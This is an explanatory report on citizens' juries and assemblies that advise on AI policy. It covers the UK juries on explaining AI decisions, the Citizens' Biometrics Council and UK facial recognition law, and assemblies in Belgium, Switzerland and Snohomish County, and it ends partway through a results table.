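# Citizens' Juries and Assemblies on AI Policy

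## How a citizens' jury works and what makes its advice legitimate

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, usually 12 to 30, who spend several days hearing witnesses on a question of public policy, discuss it and give an answer. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American civic organisation, devised the format in 1971. It is one kind of mini-public, a general term for groups of ordinary people, chosen to reflect a population's diversity, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give advice. Health researchers asked such groups about genetic testing and cancer screening well before anyone asked them about artificial intelligence (AI). The appeal is much the same in both fields. Experts can estimate how often a diagnostic system will be wrong, but expertise can't determine how much error a patient should accept in return for an explanation, and most people have never had reason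 to form a view.

### From the question to the reply

A mini-public usually involves two organisations. The commissioning body, an authority or company, asks for the advice and should respond to it. The convenor designs and runs the exercise. The first job is to set the question. The good-practice principles in *Before the Assembly*, DemocracyNext's guide for convenors, are based on an analysis of close to 300 assemblies and call for the objective to be set out as a clear task. A group asked what should happen about AI in general has nothing definite to decide.

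The convenor then chooses the members by random selection or purposive recruitment. Random selection is a lottery, usually adjusted so that the members match the population in age, sex, education and region. In practice the convenor invites a large random set of people and draws the final group from those who accept, so the lottery misses everyone who would never accept. In purposive recruitment, the convenor or an agency it hires picks people by hand to cover chosen backgrounds and views. This can guarantee seats for groups from which a lottery would draw only one or two people, but it gives the recruiter a good deal of discretion.

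The members then hear and question witnesses, some of them neutral and some arguing a side. Facilitators split the members into small groups and keep confident talkers from taking over. The members draft recommendations or vote on set options, and the commissioning body replies, though nothing in the format forces it to. Uptake, meaning how far an authority answers the recommendations, adopts them or visibly uses them in a decision, varies greatly.

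A citizens' assembly follows the same steps with more people, usually 40 or more, who meet over several days or weekends and vote on recommendations. A public dialogue, a British form, ends with a report on the range of informed views, and participants do not have to reach a common verdict. Surveys, by contrast, collect the opinions respondents already have. An open consultation takes comments from anyone who chooses to send them, which favours organisations with a stake in the matter and people with time to write.

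### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2018 the British government asked two bodies to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The task involves a difficult trade-off because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. *Project explAIn* (2019), the two bodies' interim report, says they used juries because surveys and focus groups gauge opinion quickly but leave little room to explore such a complex subject.

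The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester. Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a social enterprise, ran them with the Jefferson Center. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and sat for five days in February 2019. The organisers recruited by advertising, mainly on a job website, rather than by drawing lots across the population. From 451 applicants, they selected 18 per city to match the census for England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the spread of opinion about automated decisions in a survey of 2,074 adults. Jurors received £500 each, plus £25 for expenses. The match was reasonably close, though graduates made up 33%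 of the jurors against 27% of the population, and people who never look at job sites had little chance of being selected.

On the first two days jurors heard one witness on the trade-off itself, one on data protection law, an advocate for accuracy and an advocate for explanation. On the third and fourth days they worked through four scenarios. The National Health Service (NHS) uses AI to diagnose strokes, and to match donated kidneys to patients. A company uses it to shortlist job applicants. A police force uses it to pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each scenario the organisation could choose among the same three imaginary systems, and after discussion in small groups the jurors voted anonymously. These are the votes of all 36:

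| Scenario | System A (fully explained, right in 75% of cases) | System B (partly explained, right in 85%) | System C (unexplained, right in 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offender selection | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors wanted a fast, correct result. One Coventry group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner needs to know they have won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. Jurors saw job applicants and offenders differently, because an applicant can use an explanation to do better next time and an offender can challenge it. They also thought the data in these cases was more likely to be biased, and they doubted that a vacancy has one best candidate, which makes accuracy less important there. None of the 36 jurors concluded that AI decisions should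 come with an explanation in every context.

There is reason for caution about the health result, because the framing favoured accuracy. The organisers chose the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, and real systems may differ far less. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute conceded that some experts consider the trade-off a false dichotomy, that they had left out information about how robust the systems were, and that the wording may have led jurors to picture themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. Van der Veer and colleagues add that on health, jurors heard from people close to the receiving end of the decisions, including a kidney patient waiting for a donor, while on jobs and policing they heard from the professionals who would use the systems. Given majorities of 31 and 33, a fairer framing would more likely have reduced the result than reversed it, but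 the juries' results cannot confirm this.

Jurors met policymakers at a workshop in May 2019, according to HeRC, a health research centre involved in the work. The ICO and the Turing published the finished guidance a year later. *What are the contextual factors?*, the ICO's page in that guidance, lists five things that affect the explanation people want: the domain, the impact on the individual, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. The ICO credits the list to its own research, "particularly with members of the public", and gives criminal justice and healthcare as examples of domains where people want to know different things. This matches the juries' finding, though the ICO does not name the juries there.

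In both hospital scenarios the jurors chose a system that gave no explanation, but the ICO did not tell hospitals that they could do without one. It suggested that where a decision rests on biological data, as in a medical diagnosis, organisations might lead with what the result means for the patient and how safe and reliable the system is. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute had already argued in 2019 that people who would give up the reasoning behind a decision might still want other information. The jurors distinguished between contexts, and officials decided how to use that distinction. The resulting guidance also has fairly little legal force. *Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, describes itself as good practice and not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after Parliament changed data law in June 2025.

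### Why 36 people are not a poll

Thirty-one votes out of 36 is 86%, and it is tempting to read that as 86% of the public. The arithmetic of sampling does not allow it. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is widest when opinion splits evenly. For 4,000 people it comes to about 1.5 percentage points. For 50, the size of the Citizens' Biometrics Council that advised on facial recognition in Britain, it comes to about 14. If half of a random group of 50 favours a ban, support in the whole population could plausibly lie anywhere between 36% and 64%. For 36 people the margin is 16 points, and for a single jury of 18 it is 23.

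Even these figures make a mini-public look more reliable than it is, because they assume a true random draw and people who answer independently. Jurors volunteer and spend a week talking to one another, so one persuasive member can move several votes. The job-shortlisting scenario shows how much this can matter. Both juries had the same materials, presentations and facilitators, but Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry voted for System B.

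A survey can properly measure how common a view is among the public. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) surveyed 4,010 adults from a panel recruited at random, and a second wave (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513. But respondents in the first wave spent an average of only 20 minutes on the survey, and each considered nine uses of AI. A regulator can learn from their answers that 72% of adults found driverless cars concerning, but not what those adults would think after a week with the evidence.

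The surveys and the juries differ on whether explanation matters more than accuracy. In 2022 the most common survey answer, from 31% of respondents, was that humans should make the final decision and be able to explain it. NatCen, whose panel supplied the second sample, reports that the public again put explainability first. The 2023 report also says the 2019 juries found that people prioritise explainability, which is wrong for both health scenarios. It is probably too soon to credit the difference to deliberation, because participants in the studies behind *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* put accuracy first without a week of hearings. They read short definitions and used a slider to make the trade-off for particular applications. Considering a concrete case, such as a stroke, may affect people's answers as much as five days of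 discussion.

### Five questions about legitimacy

If a jury's authority cannot come from counting heads, it has to come from how the exercise works and who controls it. Five questions cover most of that:

1. Who commissions the exercise and pays for it?
2. Who frames the question?
3. Who picks the members?
4. Who picks the evidence?
5. Who must answer the advice?

A sponsor with a stake in the outcome can choose a comfortable subject or quietly drop an unwelcome result. This concern is greatest when an AI company pays for a forum about its own products. The 2019 juries do well on sponsorship because a regulator and a publicly funded research centre paid for them, and neither was selling a system. They do worse on framing because the organisations that commissioned them helped write the scenarios, and the twenty-point accuracy gap between the fully explained system and the unexplained one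 strongly shaped the choice.

The convenor picked both the members and the witnesses. It chose the members using public benchmarks, the census and the opinion survey, so an outsider can check the selection. To check the evidence for bias, it recruited an oversight panel of three people with no interest in a particular verdict, who reviewed the scenarios, witness briefs and presentations. The panel was a real safeguard, although the convenor chose it too. In response to their advice, the jurors got the workshop and an unnamed credit in the guidance. People who responded to the open consultation on the draft, which closed in January 2020, arguably got a better answer, because the ICO published a summary of their responses with its own comments (ICO, 2020).

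### Whether outsiders should defer

Good answers to all five questions would show that a jury treated its members fairly, but not why anyone else should care what 36 strangers concluded. James Fishkin, the American political scientist behind the Deliberative Poll, has the best-known answer. A Deliberative Poll gathers a random sample of several hundred people, gives them balanced briefings and time for discussion, and then records their opinions. Fishkin argues that an ordinary poll collects first impressions, because each voter has one vote among millions and little reason to study a policy closely. The deliberating sample shows what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn. Everyone is equally likely to be invited, so the sample also avoids the bias of a public meeting, which attracts the keen and the articulate.

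Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks this argument relies on two claims that conflict. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) identifies them as the claims that a mini-public is a filter, which improves raw opinion, and a mirror, which reflects the people. If its authority comes from improving opinion, there is no reason to insist on ordinary citizens, since adding experts or foreigners, or removing the biased, might well produce better judgements. If its authority comes from reflecting the people, deliberation undermines it, because people who have studied a question for days no longer think like the public they came from. A faithful sample of a divided public is also divided, so its majority cannot be like every citizen.

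This leads to the charge of blind deference, which Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defines as deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect their decision to match the one you would have made with the relevant information. In the job-shortlisting vote, 20 jurors chose System B and 16 chose something else after hearing the same evidence. A woman who was not there has no way of knowing which side she would have joined. If the vote bound her, she would be obeying people who are neither accountable to her nor reliably like her.

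The philosopher Robert Goodin replied that deference can rest on judgement. A citizen might accept majority decisions because she is convinced that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont grants that such deference would not be blind. But the argument gives little support to a small jury, because it depends on the jury's majority reflecting the public's, and a 20 to 16 vote with a 16-point margin of error cannot guarantee that. Fishkin responds that mini-publics are a second-best strategy for a world in which most people will not deliberate. Lafont answers that letting a few decide while the many follow leads away from self-government.

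The best reply is that Lafont's argument is nearly all correct but is aimed at mini-publics with the power to decide. Nobody has to defer to an advisory jury. Its members offer reasons that outsiders can inspect and reject, and the decision stays with an authority that the public can hold to account. Lafont herself says that she opposes only decision-making power that bypasses the citizenry. She would like campaigners to use mini-publics to challenge settled majorities. Many issues in AI policy are new or uncertain, and on such issues she sees a role for mini-publics because people need a trustworthy guide to the main arguments before making up their own minds.

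This reply works only if people outside the room hear about the advice and can press officials for a response, which makes the question of who must answer more important than the other four. It also limits how officials may use a verdict. A minister may cite a jury's reasons, as Lafont would allow, but may not claim that the public has spoken, because no group of 36 people has the authority to speak for the public.

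## The Citizens' Biometrics Council and facial recognition law in the UK

The Citizens' Biometrics Council was a mini-public of 50 people that sat in 2020. The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), an independent research institute that works on data and AI, conceived and designed the Council and chose its evidence. Unlike the 2019 juries, which advised a regulator that had guidance to write, the Council was not advising a regulator, and no authority had undertaken to reply to it.

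The Council considered technology that recognises people, or draws conclusions about them, from bodily data such as faces, fingerprints and voices. Police use of facial recognition caused much of the controversy. The software converts a face into a set of measurements and searches a database for similar sets, so a match indicates only how similar two faces are. Retrospective facial recognition uses a stored image, such as a still from a security camera. Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a police camera with a watchlist. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police ran trials from 2016. In August 2020, when the pandemic had interrupted the Council's work, the Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework and ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully.

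### Who sat on the Council

*The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) is the fullest account of the council. The Ada Lovelace Institute used purposive recruitment. Hopkins Van Mil, the public engagement firm that ran the workshops, had a market research agency find people around Bristol and Manchester who differed in age, ethnicity, disability, type of work, social background and attitude to the use of data. Including a range of attitudes is important because a council on surveillance could easily fill up with people who already dislike it. The institute aimed for 60 members, but the pandemic forced some to withdraw. It recruited a few replacements, and 50 people took part in most of the workshops.

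Ada also set up three smaller groups, called Community Voices, for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Charities and community organisations recruited seven to twelve people for each. The groups met for about two hours before the Council began, to suggest what it should consider, and again afterwards to review its findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council. Many facial recognition systems make more mistakes with Black and Asian faces, and the people with most to lose from these errors would be a small minority in any group that matched the census. The arrangement worked less well for the LGBTQI+ group, whose members noticed that the Council talked much more about racial injustice than about prejudice against gay or transgender people.

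The Bristol and Manchester groups met separately, and the total of 60 hours of workshops covers both, so no member attended all of it. When lockdown began in March 2020, Bristol had finished two of its three planned weekends and Manchester had finished one. The remaining workshops took place on Zoom that September and October, in sessions of two hours or less. By then members had lived through a lockdown and seen the Black Lives Matter protests in the news, and they discussed both contact tracing and racial injustice.

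### Thirty recommendations and no vote

The council's members had to decide which uses of biometric technology are acceptable. Because the question was broad, their answers varied in scope. Some members wanted a "Biometrics Act" under which offenders could go to prison. Others wanted gyms to delete a customer's data when the customer leaves.

The Ada Lovelace Institute counts 30 recommendations. Small groups wrote them in the final workshops and the whole Council never voted on them, so Peppin presents them as a range of conclusions, not a consensus. This makes the Council closer to a public dialogue than to a citizens' assembly. It also means that the number of members who supported each recommendation is unknown.

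Some of the recommendations contradict each other. One sets an accuracy standard of "99% for police uses and at least 95% in other uses", while another requires 100%. Members reported mixed views on policing. Cameras watching a crowd outside a railway station seemed acceptable to them, but body-worn cameras did not, because of their effect on Black people and other minorities. They accepted that national security could justify some use. One recommendation was that these technologies "shouldn't be rolled out on a large scale" until Parliament had passed laws.

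The 99% standard is the hardest of these to apply because the recommendation does not specify which error rate it means, although the members had heard experts explain the difference. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a live camera and five of them are on the watchlist. If 99% accuracy means that the system wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 innocent people. Even if it also catches all five wanted people, around 95% of its alerts will be wrong. If 99% accuracy means instead that the system finds 99 of every 100 wanted people, the standard does not limit false alarms. The recommendation does show that the members expected a higher standard from the police than from a shop, which is a value judgement of the kind that mini-publics are arguably meant to make.

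### The convenor's own position

The Council's conclusions are open to an obvious suspicion because the Ada Lovelace Institute, which selected the evidence, was also campaigning for a pause on facial recognition. It could have got the answer it wanted without anyone acting in bad faith. In 2019, before it recruited members or chose speakers, the institute called for a moratorium on facial recognition until the right legal and ethical conditions were in place. In January 2020, the month before the first workshop, its director, Carly Kind, called reform "both necessary and urgent" in a statement carried in Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*. Undated slides by the institute list the Council as one of its activities, next to "Advocating voluntary pause on further deployments".

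The Ada Lovelace Institute defends its approach in *How to make a Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) by arguing that neutral material does not exist, since anyone who summarises evidence also interprets it. It tried instead to offer a balance of partial views and let members question all of them. The list of 14 speakers supports this fairly well. Three came from technology companies, two from the ICO, one from the Metropolitan Police and one from the office of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner. Two were former commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras, and only one came from a privacy campaign, Big Brother Watch.

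An oversight group advised on topics, evidence and balance. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*, the group's members included the Metropolitan Police's head of intelligence and covert policing and a director of the technology company Yoti. Neither had any reason to help Ada argue for a moratorium. The group was less independent than it could have been, since three of its members also spoke to the Council and so helped to check a programme in which they appeared. Ada also hired an outside evaluator, Ursus Consulting, which observed workshops and planning meetings and collected feedback from Council members and witnesses. Peppin left the evaluator's findings for separate publication, so the Council's report contains no outside assessment of whether the evidence was fair.

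The recommendations are some evidence against the charge that the council simply adopted the view of its convenor, the Ada Lovelace Institute. If it had, it would probably not have accepted cameras outside railway stations. Ada interpreted the discussions as showing that members thought the problem needed more than sweeping bans.

The members did agree with Ada that new law was needed, and one remarked that every speaker had told them the matter needed sorting out. The speakers' agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were chosen for that view, because by 2020 it was hard to find an authority who disagreed. The ICO and both former commissioners had said that the law was no longer fit for purpose, and the Court of Appeal had found it deficient. Bias in the choice of speakers is a stronger objection to the recommendation to hold back large-scale use, which was the closest to Ada's own campaign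 and the one on which the police and the companies had most to lose.

### Looking for someone to answer

The Ada Lovelace Institute told members from the start that it could not promise action on their advice, because it had no power over policy. It could, however, publicise the results. The institute reported that by August 2021 it had discussed the Council with more than 20 charities, journalists and research organisations, and that the *Financial Times*, *Politico* and *Nature* had mentioned it. This publicity helps with Lafont's requirement that people outside the Council can hear the advice, but it is not a decision by an authority.

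Ada had also commissioned the Ryder Review, an independent legal review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder. According to the project page, the Council's recommendations would feed into the Review, although Peppin describes the two as independent and parallel enquiries. *Countermeasures* (Chang, 2022) summarises the Review, which found the existing protections fragmented and unclear. Data protection law gave its strongest safeguards only to biometric data that identifies a person, which left out systems that sort people by supposed mood or character. Human rights law did not adequately cover private companies. The Review called for a new statutory framework and a national Biometrics Ethics Board. Several Council members had also asked for an ethics committee, but lawyers examining the same gaps could easily have reached that idea on their own.

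Chang drew on both the Review and the Council to recommend primary legislation, a dedicated regulator and a public register of uses by public bodies. She also renewed Ada's call for a moratorium, this time on identifying people in publicly accessible places and on some uses that sort people into categories, until Parliament passes comprehensive legislation. Most of this policy matched the Council's advice, but the moratorium went further. Council members had objected to large-scale rollout before legislation, and some had been content with cameras watching crowds.

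### The ICO asks for a second opinion

The ICO was the first public authority to seek the Council's advice. It was drafting guidance for organisations that use biometric data, and in November 2022 it put its proposals to 30 of the original 50 members. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes three online workshops, totalling just over five hours, in which ICO staff presented their plans and took questions. Hopkins Van Mil had contacted all the original members, and 32 volunteered within 48 hours. Each participant received £130. People who return after two years are likely to be the most committed, so the 30 were probably less varied than the original 50 in at least that respect.

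Members broadly welcomed the proposals and thought the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their earlier concerns. They liked how it dealt with fairness, bias and consent, but were much less convinced that anyone would have to comply. Several doubted that a fine of millions of pounds would trouble a company worth billions, and others asked how the ICO would even find out who was using the technology. When the organisers asked whether binding rules, such as laws or industry standards, mattered more than advisory guidance, 25 of 29 members said they did.

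The ICO could not give the Council's members what they wanted most, because it can enforce the law but not write it. It published the draft in August 2023 and credited the Council by name, saying that the discussions "have helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". This shows that the ICO took the discussions into account, and it is more explicit than the credit given to the 2019 jurors, which did not name them. But neither the ICO's statement nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's account of the workshops identifies a passage in the draft that changed because of what a member said, so an outsider cannot tell what difference the discussions made.

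### The government gathers its own evidence

Only ministers and Parliament could make binding rules, and the government wanted to expand police use of facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office, the department responsible for policing in England and Wales, opened a consultation on a new legal framework. It wanted stronger rules in place before police used the technology on a "significantly greater scale", according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition technology use*. In the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, ministers said they had listened to police officers, civil society groups, academics and regulators. They relied on a survey to gauge public trust.

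That survey, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), came out with the consultation and covered 3,920 adults in England and Wales. The Home Office reported that 97% thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use retrospective facial recognition, and that 88% thought the same of live facial recognition to locate suspects. "At least sometimes" is a low bar, since someone who would allow a live camera only during a hunt for a murderer counts towards the 88% just as much as someone who would put one on every high street. In Ada's 2019 survey, 55% of people wanted the government to limit police use of the technology. The two results are compatible, since many people could accept police use of the technology and also want limits on it.

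The Home Office and Sciencewise, a programme that supports public dialogues on science and technology, also funded the AI in Policing dialogue, in which 58 people heard from specialists in AI and policing in online and in-person workshops. Science & Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* reports that participants saw great potential in AI, were impressed by its speed, and thought it could reduce human error and help prevent crime. They worried about data breaches, biased mistakes and the loss of human contact, and they expected police to review a system's output before making any decision. The Council's members had said much the same about keeping people involved. But this dialogue covered police use of AI in general, so it can't settle where police should place live facial recognition cameras or who should be on a watchlist.

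A second exercise dealt with facial recognition directly. The Home Office published its findings as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue* and describes the exercise as targeted engagement with under-represented groups. Its purpose was therefore similar to that of Ada's Community Voices groups. The findings don't represent the views of a cross-section of the public, although the term "public dialogue" could suggest that they do.

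Critics who distrust the Council because Ada wanted a moratorium should have the same doubt about these exercises, because the Home Office has an interest in expanding the use of facial recognition. It spent £12.6 million on the technology in the year before the consultation, paid for the survey and the dialogues, and will write the bill. Readers of evidence from either the Council or the Home Office need to know who chose the speakers and the questions.

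### The promise of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to the consultation, commits the government to specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies and to a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the announcement issued the same day, adds some detail. The table compares the Council's main requests with the commitments in that announcement and in the introduction to the response.

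| What Council members asked for | What the Home Office committed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that define acceptable use | A statute for police and other public bodies, and a separate legal code for businesses using facial recognition against crime | Largely promised |
| One independent oversight body with "teeth" | A watchdog that takes over existing roles and could seek court injunctions in extreme cases | Promised in outline |
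| No large-scale rollout before legislation | £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans | Not met |
| 99% accuracy for police uses | Independent testing, with no percentage | Partly met |
| Removal of racial bias before use | Rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Largely promised |
| Licences for users, and compensation when companies do wrong | No commitment | Not met |
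| Consent and opt-outs in commercial use | No commitment, though the business code could include them | Open |
| Legislation developed jointly with the public, without government in the lead | A consultation, a survey and a dialogue, with the Home Office deciding | Not met |

The clearest conflict is over timing, because the Home Office has paid for more vans before Parliament has seen a bill. It argues that police already work under legal requirements, however scattered, and that the technology catches dangerous people. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year, but it offers no comparison with similar areas without cameras, so the fall is weak evidence of the cameras' effect. A member of the Council might accept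 all of those arrests and still object to buying the vans before legislating, because the Council's recommendation was about who sets the limits and when.

The resemblance in the other rows does not show that the Council had any influence. The introduction to the Home Office's response lists the evidence behind its proposals: the consultation, meetings with civil society groups, academics, police, commissioners and regulators, the survey of 3,920 adults, and the dialogue with under-represented groups. The list does not include the Council. Officials may still have met its ideas indirectly, through Ada's work or the ICO's, but by 2026 a statute and a stronger regulator had plenty of other advocates, and the government could have arrived at the same proposals without the Council. The Court of Appeal and the Ryder Review had already exposed the gaps. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026)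 reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter on the minimum human rights protections they expected. Even techUK, the technology industry's trade body, wanted clear and consistent regulation.

None of this is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November 2026 and said he looked forward to the details "when the Police Reform Bill is laid before Parliament". In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a given use is acceptable, and how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses. He also wants to know whether the new watchdog will have enough money and expertise, a doubt Council members had raised about the ICO in 2022. On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened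 an inquiry into technology in policing. According to the committee's *New inquiry* (2026), it will examine how police forces adopt new technologies and whether they deliver the intended benefits.

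## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Belgium, Switzerland and the United States

No authority had promised to respond to the Citizens' Biometrics Council, and the Home Office, which could have acted on its advice, had not asked for it. This suggests the hypothesis that authorities use advice when they asked for it and have power over the question. Three assemblies outside Britain allow a rough test because their sponsors had very different powers. In Belgium, the national government convened 60 people while it chaired the Council of the European Union (EU). In French-speaking Switzerland, a university convened 40 people. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, the elected county council backed an assembly on the county's own use of AI.

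### Belgium and a law already agreed

EU governments take six-month turns chairing the Council of the EU, where national ministers pass laws jointly with the European Parliament. Belgium's foreign ministry used its country's turn, from January to June 2024, to hold a citizens' panel on AI. It chose AI because the topic had become so widely discussed. The ministry had also run a panel on European democracy in 2021, which produced 50 recommendations.

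Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a project page by a consultancy that worked on the panel, says that the ministry chose 60 people from across Belgium by lot. They met over three weekends, starting on 24 February 2024, and approved their text on 21 April. Agence Europe's *beEU 2024 citizen panel to make recommendations on future of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes their task as making recommendations on the future of AI in Europe, which is a very broad task. The presidency's own account, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), says that they adopted the text, a "citizen vision" with nine key messages, "almost unanimously".

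The messages are mostly principles. OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, reports that the panel wanted humans to keep control of every decision made by AI. Members considered deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) far more dangerous than existing legislation reflected. They also called for AI that is inclusive and respects the environment. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, they wanted AI to assist people at work, not replace them.

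The panel came too late to change the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. Negotiators had reached political agreement in December 2023, more than two months before the panel's first weekend. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, while the panel was still under way, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. The members presented their report to political leaders on 25 May. According to the EU Belgian Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, one of the report's important conclusions was that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the Act. For example, the Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, while the panel wanted human control of all AI decisions.

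The panel was not meant to change the Act, though. *The public needs input, and consensus, on how they should shape AI* quotes the website Democracy Technologies, which described the aim as helping to shape a European vision, not debating a particular law. The ministry hoped the messages would inspire the next European Commission's 2024–2029 agenda and Belgium's positions. The Act also left a lot to later guidelines and standards, so advice in May 2024 could still have been useful.

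It would be very hard to tell whether the citizens' vision influenced policy. A call for inclusive and ethical AI contains no specific request that a minister could refuse, and an official who favours human oversight has plenty of other reasons to favour it. The reception was friendly. AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations, quotes Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, on the need to leave no one behind. OIDP says that Belgian and European institutions welcomed the vision. But these responses do not show which of the members' nine messages anyone intended to act on.

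### Twenty proposals from French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly met on four full days in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, convened it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot, designed and ran the meetings. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), documents unusually well how members were selected.

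The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers sent each one a survey on AI and an invitation to volunteer, and 734 people answered the survey. Only 177 of them, 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days. People with a university education made up 44% of survey respondents and 49% of volunteers. The organisers then weighted each volunteer's chance of selection, which reduced the share of graduates among the final 40 to 37.5%. The weighting had less effect on political balance, as people who placed themselves clearly on the right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the assembly. Weighting also cannot correct for anything the organisers did not measure, such as being interested enough in AI to set aside four days.

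The members did not have a set question to answer. They spent the first weekend hearing speakers and choosing issues, cut eight clusters of issues to five on the third day, and wrote their proposals on the fourth. Where they disagreed on what to keep, they voted, but the report gives no threshold and no vote counts, so a reader can't tell a unanimous proposal from a narrow one. The 20 proposals include:

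- a new federal office for AI
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label certifying that a human made a work
- an independent body to audit ethical compliance

The survey had a response rate of about 10%, so it gives only a rough idea of what the wider public wanted. Respondents could pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, and only 9% of their choices went to preventing unemployment and supporting workers, compared with 36% for privacy and personal data. The assembly made work one of its five issues. Deliberation may have raised its importance, but a group choosing five issues will naturally include some that people limited to two choices leave out.

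The members' proposal for sustainable funding for AI research should be read with caution. It gave EPFL as the first example, along with Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise the assembly and gave the main introduction to AI, and members on average viewed AI more favourably by the end. This does not show that EPFL steered them. In the survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies, so many members probably arrived well disposed to public research. In the exit survey, members scored EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that they felt no pressure. However, they could not know what they would have proposed after hearing a different introduction.

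No authority had agreed to respond to the members' proposals. Only the Swiss federal authorities could set up a federal office, and they had not asked for the advice. The EPFL AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the project, and the final report names no public body required to answer the members. Two members of the lower house of parliament spoke on the first day, but they could not commit parliament to anything. The assembly's members presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". The EPFL AI Center's own summary, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, calls the report a compass for policymakers and civil society.

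### Snohomish County writes rules for itself

The American assembly had a much narrower subject, how the county government should use AI, and a sponsor with direct power over it. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, was looking for places to try the format and found two willing members of the county council, Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat. The council backed the assembly by three votes to one in July 2025, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald.

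Barrett and Greene's *A new way to hear from the public* describes the recruitment. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, partly to reach people with no permanent address. It then selected 40 people who reflected the county's population, using software that National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* identifies as Panel. Only 32 of the 40 turned up on the first day, and 29 took part in the final decisions. Five foundations paid for the project, and members received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026. Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive had addressed the assembly, so its praise is less credible than its drop-out figures, which do not make the project look good.

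Members learned that the county was already using Microsoft Copilot, licence-plate cameras and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. They heard from academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a public radio report, quotes the county's explanation that the executive kept staff away to protect the process's independence. Nehring had wanted the IT department to attend. The executive's decision left members writing rules for employees they could not question.

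The members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 did. Barrett and Greene and KNKX give these results:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Use AI only if it is the best solution to the problem | 100% |
| Tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system | Over 95% |
| Have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Over 95% |
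| Audit AI systems as often as their level of risk requires | Over 95% |
| Create a "human oversight board" of experts, residents and county employees | At least 80% |
| Use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job | 79%, not passed |

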